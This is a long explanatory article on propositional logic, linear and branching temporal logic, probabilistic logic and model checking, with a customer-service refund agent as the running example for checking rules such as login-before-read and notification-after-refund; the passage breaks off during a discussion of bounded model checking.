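# Temporal logic and propositional constraints as specification languages for AI behaviour

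## What a machine-checkable property of behaviour is

Propositional logic and temporal logic are formal languages for stating what a computer system may and may not do, precisely enough that a program can check whether the system complies. Propositional logic combines simple true-or-false statements with *and*, *or*, *not* and *if-then*. Temporal logic adds words for order and time, such as *always* and *eventually*. Engineers have used both for decades to find faults in circuits and software. Researchers now also apply them to neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose numerical settings come from training, and to agents, in which a large language model (a neural network that generates text) chooses which software tool to call next.

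Every such check has three parts. The first is the specification, a formula stating which behaviour is acceptable. The second is either a description of the system or a record of something it did. The third is a procedure that compares the first two and returns a verdict, without a person or an AI judge assessing the particular case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, uses a similar division into a safety specification, a world model (a description of how the system's surroundings behave) and a verifier.

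Checking only the final answer is often not enough to judge an agent's behaviour. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a codebase. In one run, it searches the code, opens a file and answers from what it found. In another, it gives the identical answer without looking anything up. Both runs pass a test of the answer. Formulas over the record of tool calls distinguish them, because only the first run satisfies "a search comes before the answer" and "every name in the answer appears in some tool's output".

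A customer-service agent will serve as the example from here on. Four kinds of event matter: `login` (the customer proves who they are), `read` (the agent opens the customer's record), `refund` and `notify` (the agent tells the customer about the refund). The shop has three rules:

- The limit rule: if the amount exceeds the limit, the answer is "refuse".
- The login rule: no read before login.
- The notification rule: after every refund there comes, sooner or later, a notification.

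Rules of this kind are ordinary business requirements. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) lists "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed" as one rule a shop might give a language-model assistant. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses authentication before data access as its example of an ordering constraint that an agent's plan may violate even when the plan reads fluently.

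### Truth at a single moment

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is either true or false at a given moment. The limit rule uses two, `over_limit` (the amount exceeds the limit) and `refuse` (the answer is "refuse"). Two atomic propositions have four combinations of truth values, and a truth table lists the result of each connective for each combination.

| `over_limit` | `refuse` | not `refuse` | `over_limit` and `refuse` | `over_limit` or `refuse` | if `over_limit` then `refuse` |
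|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

The last column shows the limit rule. It is false only in the row where the amount is over the limit and the agent does something other than refuse. For amounts within the limit, the rule holds whatever the agent answers. An agent that refuses every request therefore satisfies the rule, so a shop that wants to pay any refunds needs another rule that requires the agent to pay them.

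A formula is satisfiable if at least one row makes it true, and valid if every row does. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, because any row that makes the negation true is an exception to the formula. A machine can therefore check that a property always holds by searching for a single exception and finding none.

Suppose engineers describe the refund code with two formulas: if `over_limit` then `flagged`, and if `flagged` then `refuse`. To prove the limit rule, a program adds the rule's negation (`over_limit` and not `refuse`) to these formulas and searches for values that make all three true. No such values exist, because `over_limit` forces `flagged` and `flagged` forces `refuse`, but the negation requires `refuse` to be false. The rule therefore holds in every case the description allows.

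If someone adds an exception for valued customers, the second formula becomes "if `flagged` and not `vip`, then `refuse`". The same search then succeeds, with `over_limit`, `flagged` and `vip` true and `refuse` false. Those values give a programmer a counterexample to examine, a concrete case in which the system breaks the rule.

Listing every row of a truth table works only for small formulas, because each additional atomic proposition doubles the number of rows, and thirty propositions give more than a billion. SAT solvers avoid the full list by fixing a few values, working out which other values these force, and dropping all the rows that share a contradiction. They can still take too long on some formulas. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every formula. When the atomic propositions are inequalities, some rows can be arithmetically impossible, such as one in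 which "the amount is above 500" and "the amount is below 100" are both true. SMT solvers rule out such rows by combining the search over truth values with arithmetic.

### Why order needs more than a truth table

The login and notification rules concern several moments, so their basic object is the trace. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which a trace lists only the set of atomic propositions true at each step of a run. An orderly session with the agent has the trace {login}, {read}, {refund}, {notify}.

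Compare two short traces:

- {login}, {read}
- {read}, {login}

The two traces contain the same two moments. A propositional formula gets its truth value from one moment at a time, so it has the same value at the {read} moment of both traces, and likewise at the {login} moment. If a specification requires the formula to hold at every moment, or at some moment, then either both traces satisfy it or both violate it. But the login rule allows the upper trace and forbids the lower one, so no truth table over these atomic propositions can express the rule. The traces {refund}, {notify} and {notify}, {refund} show that the notification rule can't be expressed this way either.

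An *invariant* is a property that requires one propositional formula to be true in every state of a run. For example, an invariant can require that two processes never use a shared resource at the same moment. Katoen uses a cash machine to illustrate a property that is not an invariant. The machine must dispense money only after a correct PIN has been entered, and a single state does not show what happened earlier.

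Programmers often get around this by adding an atomic proposition `logged_in` that becomes true at the login and stays true. The login rule then becomes "if `read` then `logged_in`", which is an invariant, but some other code has to record the history and set `logged_in` correctly. The same method does not turn the notification rule into an invariant. A programmer can add `owed`, which is true from a refund until the notification, but `owed` being true at any given moment does not violate the rule, because the notification may still come. Only an endless run in which it never comes breaks the rule. Temporal logic has operators for both situations, so the person writing the rule does not have to add propositions by hand to track the history.

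### What a program can check, and what the verdict covers

A checker can test the same formula against all runs of a described system, all inputs to a trained network, or one recorded run. "Holds" means something different in each case.

A property can be checked against all runs of a system described as a transition system, which lists the states and the allowed steps between them. The system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce does. The check can finish even when there are infinitely many traces. Baier and Katoen (2008) explain in *Principles of Model Checking* that a program can check an invariant by starting from the initial states, following every allowed step, testing the invariant's formula in each new state and recording the states it has visited. If the number of states is finite, the program eventually runs out of new ones, and by then it has tested every state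 that any run can reach.

The verdict covers every run of the description, including runs that nobody would have thought to test, but it applies to the real system only as far as the description is accurate. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, notes that a description may include runs that cannot happen in reality, so an alarm may be false. It is worse for the description to omit a step that the real system can take, because a verdict of "holds" may then be wrong. For this reason, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says the world model should cover all potential effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

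This is hard to do when the system contains a language model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes static verification of such a pipeline as a whole as currently impractical. A coarse description of the system can still be useful. Engineers can describe the shop's permission code exactly and assume that the language model may choose any tool call at any time. If the permission code blocks every read before login, the login rule holds whatever the language model chooses. The notification rule fails in this description because the model may never call `notify`.

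**All inputs to a trained network.** Here the object being checked is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. Suppose the shop uses a small network that takes the amount and a few facts about the account and returns one score for "approve" and one for "refuse". The limit rule becomes an input-output constraint that the "refuse" score must be higher whenever the amount exceeds the limit. Even a million tests would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so showing that the constraint always holds requires a proof. As in the propositional case, the proof works by ruling out the negation. It shows that no input has an amount over the limit and an "approve" score at least as high as the "refuse" score.

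The trained parameters define the function being checked, so there is no separate description that could be wrong. But the verdict is still limited to one response to one input, within the region that the formula names. It does not cover whether the network received the amount the customer asked for, or whether the surrounding software acts on the network's answer. It no longer applies once someone retrains the network.

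A monitor reads a single recorded run, or trace, step by step. It needs no description of the system, so it suits agents whose inner workings are inaccessible. A trace is finite, but the rules also cover whatever may happen after it ends. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use three verdicts, taken from earlier work on monitoring. A rule is *violated* if every possible continuation of the trace breaks it, *satisfied* if every possible continuation keeps it, and undecided otherwise.

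In the record {login}, {read}, {refund}, the login rule is permanently satisfied because no later event can undo the fact that a login occurred. (If the shop also logged customers out, it would need a stricter rule.) The notification rule is undecided, and would remain so even after a `notify`, because another refund could follow. It also can't be violated while the record is still continuing. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run ends, when a missing event can no longer occur. Their software can block a forbidden call before it happens, but it can only detect an omission after the run.

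Some knowledge of the system helps a monitor reach a verdict earlier. If the shop's software permits only one refund per session, no second refund can follow, so the monitor can give its verdict at the `notify` event. In Bollig's formulation, the verdict depends on all runs of the system that are compatible with the observations so far, and a more precise description of the system leaves fewer such runs.

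A verdict on one run applies only to that run. One violation refutes the claim that the agent always obeys the login rule, but a thousand runs without a violation only make it more plausible. Monitoring can also support a proof about all runs. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), the report of a European research network on monitoring, points out that a monitor can test the proof's assumptions during operation and raise an alarm if one fails.

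### Deciding what counts as a refund

The labelling function is the code or judge that examines what happened and determines which atomic propositions are true of it. In a transition system, the labels are part of the description. For a network, checking an inequality between numbers determines whether a proposition is true. For an agent that writes text and calls tools, the labelling function is a separate component and the source of much of the difficulty.

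Propositions about tool calls are relatively easy to define. In *MENTOR* (2026), a system for checking the tool calls of language-model agents, users declare each atomic proposition as a tool and a true-or-false test on the call. The proposition holds at an event if the event calls that tool and passes the test. But the test can be too weak. If `login` means "a call to the login tool" and `read` means "a call to the record tool", then a session in which Ann logs in and the agent opens Bob's record satisfies the login rule. To rule this out, the tests have to compare the customer in both calls. *MENTOR* requires users to write that comparison out, because naming the customer as a parameter of the proposition does not restrict it to calls about that customer.

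Free text is harder to check because a program can't tell whether a message was a "warm greeting", or "harmful", by comparing fields. Alamdari and colleagues accept almost anything as a labelling function, including trained classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models. They prove that when their monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, but only for a labelling function that never assigns a wrong proposition and never misses a relevant one.

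They also measured how accurate some real labellers were. Six language models from 2024 and 2025 labelled individual propositions in three simulated environments. Their accuracy was between 0.87 and 0.99 in a cooking game and 0.98 or 0.99 in a set of science experiments, but only 0.77 to 0.79 in a truck-delivery problem, where the largest models did hardly better than the smallest. Newer models may well do better. Even so, small error rates add up over many labels. If errors were independent, a labeller with 0.98 accuracy would get through fifty labels without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Not every mistake changes a verdict, but some do so without being noticed. If the labeller mistakes a refund for a "goodwill credit", the notification rule isn't triggered and the monitor reports nothing.

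Some requirements do not reduce naturally to true and false. *SoK* gives the example of a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window of time, which ordinary true-or-false temporal logic cannot compute because it has no arithmetic for adding up events. One can either use a richer logic that counts, or have the labelling function count the events and output a single proposition, `rate_too_high`. With the second option, the formula is trivial and the correctness of the check depends almost entirely on the counting code.

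## 1977 to 1986: temporal logic and the first model checkers

Most early research on program correctness dealt with programs that read an input, compute and stop. Such a program is correct if it stops with an output that meets the specification for its input. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) pointed out that this definition does not cover operating systems and real-time controllers, which run indefinitely. These programs have no final output to check, and stopping is usually a fault. Their correctness depends on what happens throughout the run, such as whether every request for a resource eventually gets an answer. The customer-service agent is a program of this kind, since it may handle sessions for months.

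Pnueli classified properties by the number of separate moments they involve. An invariant involves one, because it requires the same condition to hold at every moment. A guarantee that the system grants every request involves two, the moment of the request and the same or a later moment when the system grants it. Fair queueing involves four. If user A asks at t1 and user B asks later, at t2, then the system serves A at some t3 and does not serve B at any t4 before t3. Ordinary logic can express all of these properties with explicit variables for time, and Pnueli had tried that a year earlier with Nissim Francez. He now thought explicit time variables were too powerful, since they might obscure which facts about time a proof needs.

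Pnueli instead took two operators from tense logic, F for "at some future moment" and G for "at every future moment", and counted the present as part of the future. The philosopher Arthur Prior had developed tense logic in the 1950s, partly out of an interest in free will and foreknowledge. Prior also expected it to be useful for describing time delays in computer circuits, according to a 2025 lecture by Moshe Vardi, a logician who later built on Pnueli's work (*The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*).

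### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if-then) and five temporal operators. Whether a formula is true depends on an infinite trace and a position in it, counted from 0. An atomic proposition is true at position i if it belongs to the set that the trace lists there, and the connectives work as in a truth table. The temporal operators refer to other positions:

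| Formula | True at position i if |
|---|---|
| `X φ` (next) | φ is true at position i + 1 |
| `F φ` (eventually) | φ is true at some position j ≥ i |
| `G φ` (always) | φ is true at every position j ≥ i |
| `φ U ψ` (until) | ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to j − 1 |
| `φ W ψ` (weak until) | `φ U ψ` is true at i, or φ is true at every position j ≥ i |

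A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces do. X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators. For instance, `F φ` is `true U φ`, and `G φ` is `¬F ¬φ`.

Real sessions end, but these definitions need infinite traces. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* (1996) treats a finished run as repeating its last state forever. For a log of events it is safer to add empty moments, because repeating the last entry would repeat the event. (Versions of LTL that read finite traces directly came later.)

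The two rules about order now have exact forms:

- The login rule: `(¬read) W login`
- The notification rule: `G(refund → F notify)`

The trace {login}, {read}, {refund}, {notify} satisfies the login rule, because `login` is true at position 0 and no read comes before it. The trace {read}, {login} violates it at position 0. With U in place of W, the formula would also require a login eventually, so a customer who asked about opening hours and left without logging in would cause a violation.

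In the notification rule, G applies the if-then at every position, so each position with a refund needs a notification there or later. One notification can cover several refunds, so {refund}, {refund}, {notify} satisfies the formula. A shop that wants a separate message for each refund needs a different formula. Replacing F with X would require the notification at the next position, and an unrelated log entry in between would break the rule.

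Pnueli's paper had only F and G. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport soon noted in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (1980) that these two operators cannot express some important properties, such as the login rule. Suppose two endless sessions each open with an empty moment, after which logins and reads alternate forever. The alternation starts with a login in the first session and a read in the second, so only the first obeys the rule. After the empty moment, though, both sessions contain the same two kinds of continuation, one beginning with a login and one beginning with a read. F and G can only test whether some continuation, or every continuation, has a given property, so any formula that uses no other temporal operators has the same truth value on both sessions. Until and weak until can express the rule because they also constrain the stretch *before* an event.

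A common mistake is to write the login rule as `G(read → login)`, which requires `login` to be true at the moment of each read. If `login` is a momentary event, a session in which the customer logs in and the agent then opens the record violates the formula, even though the order is correct. If `login` is a state that stays true from login until logout, the formula works, and it also forbids reading a record after the customer has logged out. The W formula permits such a read because it requires nothing after the first login.

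| Session | `(¬read) W login` | `G(read → login)` |
|---|---|---|
| `login` as an event: {login}, {read} | satisfied | violated |
| `login` as a state: {login}, {login, read} | satisfied | satisfied |
| `login` as a state, logout before the read: {login}, {}, {read} | satisfied | violated |

So nobody can tell which formula is right without knowing how the labelling function treats `login`.

Past operators make the event version easier to write. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck added them to LTL in 1985, and with them the rule becomes "always, if `read`, then `login` now or at some earlier moment". According to Vardi's lecture, they also showed that past operators add no expressive power, since every formula with them has an equivalent without them. Markey showed in 2002 that the equivalent can be exponentially longer than the original.

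### Branching time

LTL describes traces one at a time. In 1958 Saul Kripke wrote to Prior that if the future is open, time looks more like a tree than a line, because each moment has several possible successors. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, can express this branching. In CTL every temporal operator comes with a quantifier over runs, either A ("on all runs from here") or E ("on at least one run from here"), so a formula is true or false at a state of the system. The notification rule becomes `AG(refund → AF notify)`, which has the same meaning as the LTL version.

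Other properties can be expressed in only one of the two logics. For example, the shop might require that the agent always be able to transfer the customer to a human, whether or not it does so. In CTL this is `AG EF handover`, which means that at every moment of every run, at least one continuation reaches a handover. No LTL formula expresses this. Suppose a system has two states, `chat` and `handover`, and the agent starts in `chat`, where it may stay or move to `handover` and remain there. This system has the property. Removing the step from `chat` to `handover` leaves only the trace that stays in `chat` forever, which the original system could also produce. Any LTL formula that holds for all the original traces therefore holds for the reduced system too, even though that system lacks the property.

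Conversely, the LTL formula `F G ¬error`, which requires that errors eventually stop for good, has no equivalent in CTL. The obvious translation is `AF AG ¬error`, but some systems satisfy the LTL formula and not this one. Consider a system that can run without errors for any length of time, including forever, and can have at most one error, after which it runs without errors forever. Every run satisfies the LTL formula because it contains at most one error. The system does not satisfy the CTL formula, because on the run where the error never occurs, it remains possible at every moment. That run therefore never reaches a state from which all continuations are free of errors.

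The choice between the logics affects what a monitor can do. A monitor can detect a violation of the login rule in a recorded session, but it cannot determine from a recording whether a handover was possible at a moment when the agent did something else, so checking `AG EF handover` requires a description of the system. Researchers argued at length over the merits of linear and branching time, and the argument resumed when hardware companies began to standardise a specification language in 2000. Vardi describes the resulting standard, PSL, as essentially LTL with regular expressions and some hardware features, plus a branching-time extension added as a concession. He was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on Intel's linear-time candidate.

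### Safety and liveness

Lamport took up verification because a referee found an error in a simple algorithm he had submitted for mutual exclusion (keeping two processes from using a shared resource at once). The work that followed included *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). Pnueli credits the 1976 report version of that paper with the term *liveness* for the guarantee that a waiting process eventually gets its turn.

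Formally, a property is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. The login rule is a safety property because a read before any login violates it, whatever happens afterwards. The notification rule is a liveness property because, whatever the agent has done so far, a notification followed by nothing further would satisfy it.

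Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The stricter login rule `(¬read) U login` requires that the login takes place and that no read comes before it. An early read violates the rule permanently, so it isn't a liveness property. A session in which nothing ever happens also violates it, but no finite prefix of that session shows the violation, so it isn't a safety property. The rule is the conjunction of a safety property, `(¬read) W login`, and a liveness property, `F login`.

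Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains every trace whose finite beginnings can each be extended to a trace with the original property. The liveness property contains the traces with the original property and all the traces that the safety property excludes. Manolios and Trefler recount that Alpern and Schneider later did the same for properties given as automata, by splitting one automaton into a safety automaton and a liveness automaton.

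Invariants and eventualities need different kinds of proof. Pnueli proves an invariant by induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. He proves an eventuality by finding a whole number that falls with every step until the required event happens. If the agent tries at most five times to send a notification by email and then posts a letter, the number of remaining attempts works. If the agent may retry without limit, there is no such number. A deadline also removes the difficulty, because "a notification within ten moments of every refund" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation at the eleventh moment.

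### Turning a formula into a search

By 1977 it was clear that a program could in principle decide whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a temporal formula. Pnueli gave a procedure for formulas of the form `G(p → F q)` and sketched one for all the others. But the general procedure translated the formula into a more expressive logic, and its worst-case running time was a tower of exponentials whose height grew with the formula. The first practical model checkers used CTL. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France developed them independently in 1981 and 1982.

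In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986), Vardi and Wolper presented a method for LTL model checking that they described as much simpler and cleaner than existing ones. It uses the fact that every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The system can also be described as an automaton, so model checking reduces to comparing the two automata.

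These automata are Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, some of them initial and some accepting, and it moves between states as it reads a trace one set of propositions at a time. An ordinary finite automaton accepts a word if it can end in an accepting state. An infinite trace has no end, so a Büchi automaton accepts it if some run over the trace visits accepting states infinitely often.

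Here is the method at work on a small description of the shop's agent, which leaves out reading records:

- From `start` (no propositions true) the agent moves to `logged-in` (where `login` is true).
- From `logged-in` it moves to `refunded` (where `refund` is true).
- From `refunded` it either moves to `notified` (where `notify` is true) or stays in `refunded` to retry a message that did not go through.
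- In `notified` it stays forever, because the session is over.

In this description `refund` is true for as long as the agent remains in `refunded`. A retry does not pay the customer again.

Like the propositional checks, the method negates the formula and then searches for a way to make the negation true. The negation of `G(refund → F notify)` is `F(refund ∧ G ¬notify)`, which is true of a trace if a refund occurs and no notification comes at that moment or later.

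The next step is to build a Büchi automaton for the negation, which needs only two states, *look* and *pending*. It starts in *look* and can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a moment with `refund` and without `notify`, it can also move to *pending*. It can stay in *pending* as long as it reads moments without `notify`, but if `notify` appears it has no move and the run ends. Only *pending* is accepting. To accept a trace, the automaton must move to *pending* at a refund that no notification follows, but nothing it has read so far shows which refund that is. It must therefore be nondeterministic, meaning that it can have more than one possible move at the same moment. Vardi proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton can accept exactly the traces on which a proposition holds forever from some point on, a property with much the same structure.

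The third step combines the system and the automaton into a *product*, whose states are pairs. From a pair, the system takes one of its steps while the automaton reads the propositions true in the system state being left. Six pairs are reachable:

| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| (`start`, look) | (`logged-in`, look) |
| (`logged-in`, look) | (`refunded`, look) |
| (`refunded`, look) | (`refunded`, look), (`refunded`, pending), (`notified`, look), (`notified`, pending) |
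| (`refunded`, pending) | (`refunded`, pending), (`notified`, pending) |
| (`notified`, look) | (`notified`, look) |
| (`notified`, pending) | none |

An infinite path through this graph that visits *pending* infinitely often is a run of the system that breaks the rule. To find one, the last step looks for an accepting pair that is reachable from the initial pair and can reach itself again. This is enough because there are finitely many pairs, so a path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must return to one of them, and a path can go around such a cycle forever. Depth-first search finds these cycles in time proportional to the size of the graph.

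In the example, the search finds the pair (`refunded`, pending), which leads to itself. The counterexample is the run that goes from `start` through `logged-in` to `refunded` and stays there, retrying forever. Every LTL formula that fails on a finite system has a counterexample of this shape, a finite path followed by a repeating cycle, so a tool can print an infinite run in a few lines. Without the retry loop, no pair with *pending* would lie on a cycle, and the rule would hold.

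The same search can test a specification before anyone has described a system. A formula is satisfiable if its automaton accepts at least one trace, and Vardi notes that an unsatisfiable specification is most likely a mistake. The search exposes the mistake in the login rule, `G(read → login)`, because no trace can satisfy the rule if only one event happens per moment and the agent reads a record at some point.

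### Fairness

The counterexample is correct for the system as described, but an engineer may object that the mail service would not fail forever. A fairness assumption makes this objection precise by limiting the check to runs in which no component waits forever for its turn. Pnueli needed such an assumption because his descriptions of concurrent programs do not specify which process moves next, so one process could run forever while another never moved.

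Suppose that the agent logs in, pays the refund and retries, that the mail service makes the move from `refunded` to `notified`, and that the loop at `notified` counts as a step of both. A run is fair if the agent and the mail service each take infinitely many steps. The run that stays in `refunded` forever is unfair, because the mail service never takes a step.

Pnueli's procedure from 1977 handles this case. To check `G(refund → F notify)`, it deletes every state in which `notify` is true and then checks whether a fair infinite run is still possible from a state with a refund. It does this by looking for a group of states, each reachable from the others, whose steps include some from every component. Only the retry loop remains, and all of its steps belong to the agent. Every fair run from a refund therefore reaches a notification, so the rule holds under the fairness assumption. With Vardi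 and Wolper's method, a user can write the fairness assumption as a formula and check "if the run is fair, then the rule holds", so that the search ignores the unfair cycle.

The new verdict applies only to sessions where the assumption holds. If the customer's email address no longer exists, delivery may never succeed, and the proof does not cover that session. Engineers can guarantee fairness between processes by building a scheduler that gives every process its turn, but nothing comparable guarantees that a language model will eventually choose `notify`. If the shop dismissed a run as unfair because the model never made that choice, it would be assuming what it wants to prove.

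Fairness assumptions matter mostly for liveness. A read before login breaks the login rule after finitely many steps, and assuming fairness doesn't rule out this violation if those steps can continue into some fair run.

### What the search costs

A CTL model checker works through a formula from its smallest parts outwards and marks the states in which each part is true. For `EF handover`, it marks every `handover` state, then repeatedly marks every state with a step into a marked state until no new marks appear. Each part of the formula takes about one pass over the system. Vardi's lecture gives the total time as proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula.

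For LTL the bound is m times 2^O(n), where O(n) stands for at most a constant multiple of n. The exponential comes from the automaton, whose states record which parts of the formula the rest of the trace must satisfy. Each additional part can double the number of combinations, as each added variable doubles the rows of a truth table. Negating the formula before building the automaton does not increase the bound, whereas the straightforward way of building an automaton for the original formula and then reversing what it accepts would add a second exponential. No known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every formula, since the problem is PSPACE-complete and therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Vardi considers this running time reasonable because specifications are usually short, and the automaton for the notification rule needed only two states.

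The size of the system is the greater obstacle for both logics. Both bounds are linear in m, but m is the number of states in the whole system, and the state counts of components multiply when they run side by side. One session of the shop's agent has four states. Ten independent sessions have 4^10, or about a million, and twenty have about a trillion. A single 32-bit variable for the refund amount can multiply the total by about four billion. This growth is called *state explosion*.

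In the hand proofs that Pnueli discussed in 1977, the most direct method attached a separate claim to every combination of positions in the concurrent programs, so the number of claims grew as the product of the programs' lengths. He thought that any proposed method would fail on some example. But he also repeated an argument for optimism: the programmer believed the program was correct and could not have considered exponentially many cases to reach that belief, so must have had a few guiding reasons, which a good proof method would help to state.

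Later tools reduced the problem but did not remove it. Some build each pair of the product only when the search reaches it, so they may find a counterexample early. Others represent large sets of states by formulas instead of listing them, as Burch, Clarke, McMillan and colleagues did for LTL in 1990. Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. These techniques made the method practical for industry. Intel ran a feasibility study in 1990 and had its own model checkers by 2000. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for their part in developing model checking.

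## 1994 to 2013: probabilities, measured signals and finite records

An LTL or CTL model checker gives the same verdict whether a rule fails once in a million sessions or every day. For the shop's agent, it reports that the notification rule fails because one run retries the message forever. A fairness assumption removes that run, but the shop still doesn't know how many customers go without a message. The early logics also could not express a voltage or a distance directly, their definitions assumed that runs never end, and their model checkers ran out of memory on large circuits. Between 1994 and 2013 researchers found ways around each of these limits, and later work on neural networks and agents depends on the results.

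### Putting a bound on a probability

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994. Its formulas describe discrete-time Markov chains, which are transition systems with a probability on every step. In *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Katoen defines such a chain by a countable set of states, a probability for each step between two states, a probability for each starting state, and a list of the atomic propositions true in each state. The probabilities of the steps out of a state must add up to 1 and depend only on that state.

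Here is a chain for what happens after the shop's agent pays a refund. In the state `queued`, the message has failed and the agent will retry. In `closed`, the session has ended without a message.

| From | Next state and probability |
|---|---|
| `refunded` | `notified` 0.8, `queued` 0.2 |
| `queued` | `notified` 0.6, `queued` 0.2, `closed` 0.2 |
| `notified` | `notified` 1 |
| `closed` | `closed` 1 |

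PCTL replaces the CTL quantifiers "on all runs" and "on at least one run" with the operator P≥p[φ], which is true in a state if a run starting there satisfies φ with probability at least p. The formula is still either true or false, even though it is about a probability.

To check P≥0.95[F notify], a program computes the probability of ever reaching `notified` from each state. It starts with a search of the graph, which shows that `closed` can never reach `notified`, so its probability is 0. The probability for `notified` itself is 1. For every other state, the probability is the average over the next states, weighted by the chance of each step:

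- from `queued`: x = 0.6 + 0.2x, so x = 0.75
- from `refunded`: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95

The graph search has to come before the equations. The equation for `closed` would be x = x, which every number solves.

So P≥0.95[F notify] is true in `refunded` and P≥0.99[F notify] is false. PCTL also lets the user limit the number of steps. The probability of a notification within one step of `refunded` is 0.8, within two steps 0.92, and within three 0.944. This probability approaches 0.95 as the number of steps grows but never reaches it, so the chain meets the 95% requirement only when there is no step limit.

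Adding probabilities changes the result for an agent that retries until it succeeds. Suppose that `queued` leads to `notified` with probability 0.6 and otherwise back to itself. The probability x of eventually reaching `notified` then satisfies x = 0.6 + 0.4x, so x is 1. The run that retries forever still exists, so the LTL rule fails, but that run has probability 0, so P≥1[F notify] holds. Any fixed chance of success above zero gives the same result. The engineer no longer needs a separate fairness assumption, but needs to justify the fixed chance. Retries never succeed for customers without a working address, so the chain needs another state for them.

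A small change in the probabilities can also change a verdict near the threshold. If the first message gets through 78% of the time instead of 80%, the result falls from 0.95 to 0.945 and the rule fails. Someone has to estimate a mail service's rates from past deliveries, whereas a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. This is one reason researchers began applying PCTL to language models in 2025.

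### Unrolling the system into one formula

By the 1990s many model checkers stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compressed form of Boolean formulas. These tools could usually handle systems with hundreds of Boolean variables, but on some circuits the diagrams became too large for the computer's memory. Their size also depended on the order of the variables, which engineers often had to choose by hand. In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed using a SAT solver instead. SAT solvers could already handle formulas with thousands of variables. Propositional logic has no operators for time, so their method, *bounded model checking*, gives each variable a separate copy for every time step up to a chosen limit k.

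Take a small description of the shop's permission code with three variables: `t` (the session has a token), `l` (the customer has logged in) and `r` (the agent is reading the record). All three start false. After any step the session has a token, and a customer who has logged in stays logged in. The programmer has made a mistake, so the code allows a read whenever a token existed at the previous moment, without looking at the login. The rule is that `r` requires `l` at every moment. For k = 2, the question "is there a violation within two steps?" becomes this formula:

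```
start:      ¬t0 ∧ ¬l0 ∧ ¬r0
step 1:     ∧ t1 ∧ (l0 → l1) ∧ (r1 → t0)
step 2:     ∧ t2 ∧ (l1 → l2) ∧ (r2 → t1)
violation:  ∧ ((r0 ∧ ¬l0) ∨ (r1 ∧ ¬l1) ∨ (r2 ∧ ¬l2))
```

A solver can satisfy it by making `t1`, `t2` and `r2` true and everything else false. Those values give a counterexample in which the session gets a token and the agent then reads the record of a customer who never logged in. The corresponding formulas for k = 0 and k = 1 have no solution, because the first read needs a token from the moment before. A tool that raises k one step at a time therefore finds the shortest counterexample, which is usually the easiest to understand.

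If the programmer corrects the code so that a read needs an earlier login, the formula for k = 2 has no solution. This doesn't in general prove the code correct, because the formula covers only the first two steps. A system that lost track of logins after a hundred messages would pass every check with a smaller k.

The result does become a proof if k is large enough. In the corrected permission code, every reachable state is at most two steps from the start, so k = 2 is enough for this rule. The required k is seldom this small in real systems. With n Boolean variables there may be 2^n states, and the general bound that Biere and colleagues give for LTL is the number of states multiplied by a factor exponential in the length of the formula. They also define a bound that a SAT solver can compute, the length of the longest path that doesn't repeat a state, but it can be far larger than necessary.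 For example, if every state leads directly to every other, any state can be reached in one step, yet the longest such path visits all the states.

Induction can also provide a proof. Pnueli had used it by hand, and later SAT-based methods automate it in various forms, including the *k-induction* that Biere and Kröning list beside bounded checking in *SAT Based Model Checking*. For the corrected code, the solver looks for a single step from any state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. After such a step, the agent would be reading while the customer was not logged in. No such step exists, because a read needs an earlier login and logins persist. The starting state also obeys the rule, so runs of every length obey it.

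Violations of liveness properties need one more ingredient. Biere and colleagues use a three-bit register that should become empty after three shifts, because each shift moves the bits along and puts a 0 in the free place. Their faulty version puts in a 1. The property is that the register is eventually empty, so a counterexample is an endless run in which it never is. Three non-empty states in a row don't show this, since the fourth might be empty. The formula therefore also requires a step from the last state back to an earlier one or to itself. With T(a, b) for "the system can step from a to b", the formula for k = 2 is:

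```
T(x0, x1) ∧ T(x1, x2)
∧ (T(x2, x0) ∨ T(x2, x1) ∨ T(x2, x2))
∧ x0 ≠ 000 ∧ x1 ≠ 000 ∧ x2 ≠ 000
```

The start is unconstrained because the register may begin with any content. Setting all nine bits to 1 satisfies the formula, and the run can go around the loop forever.

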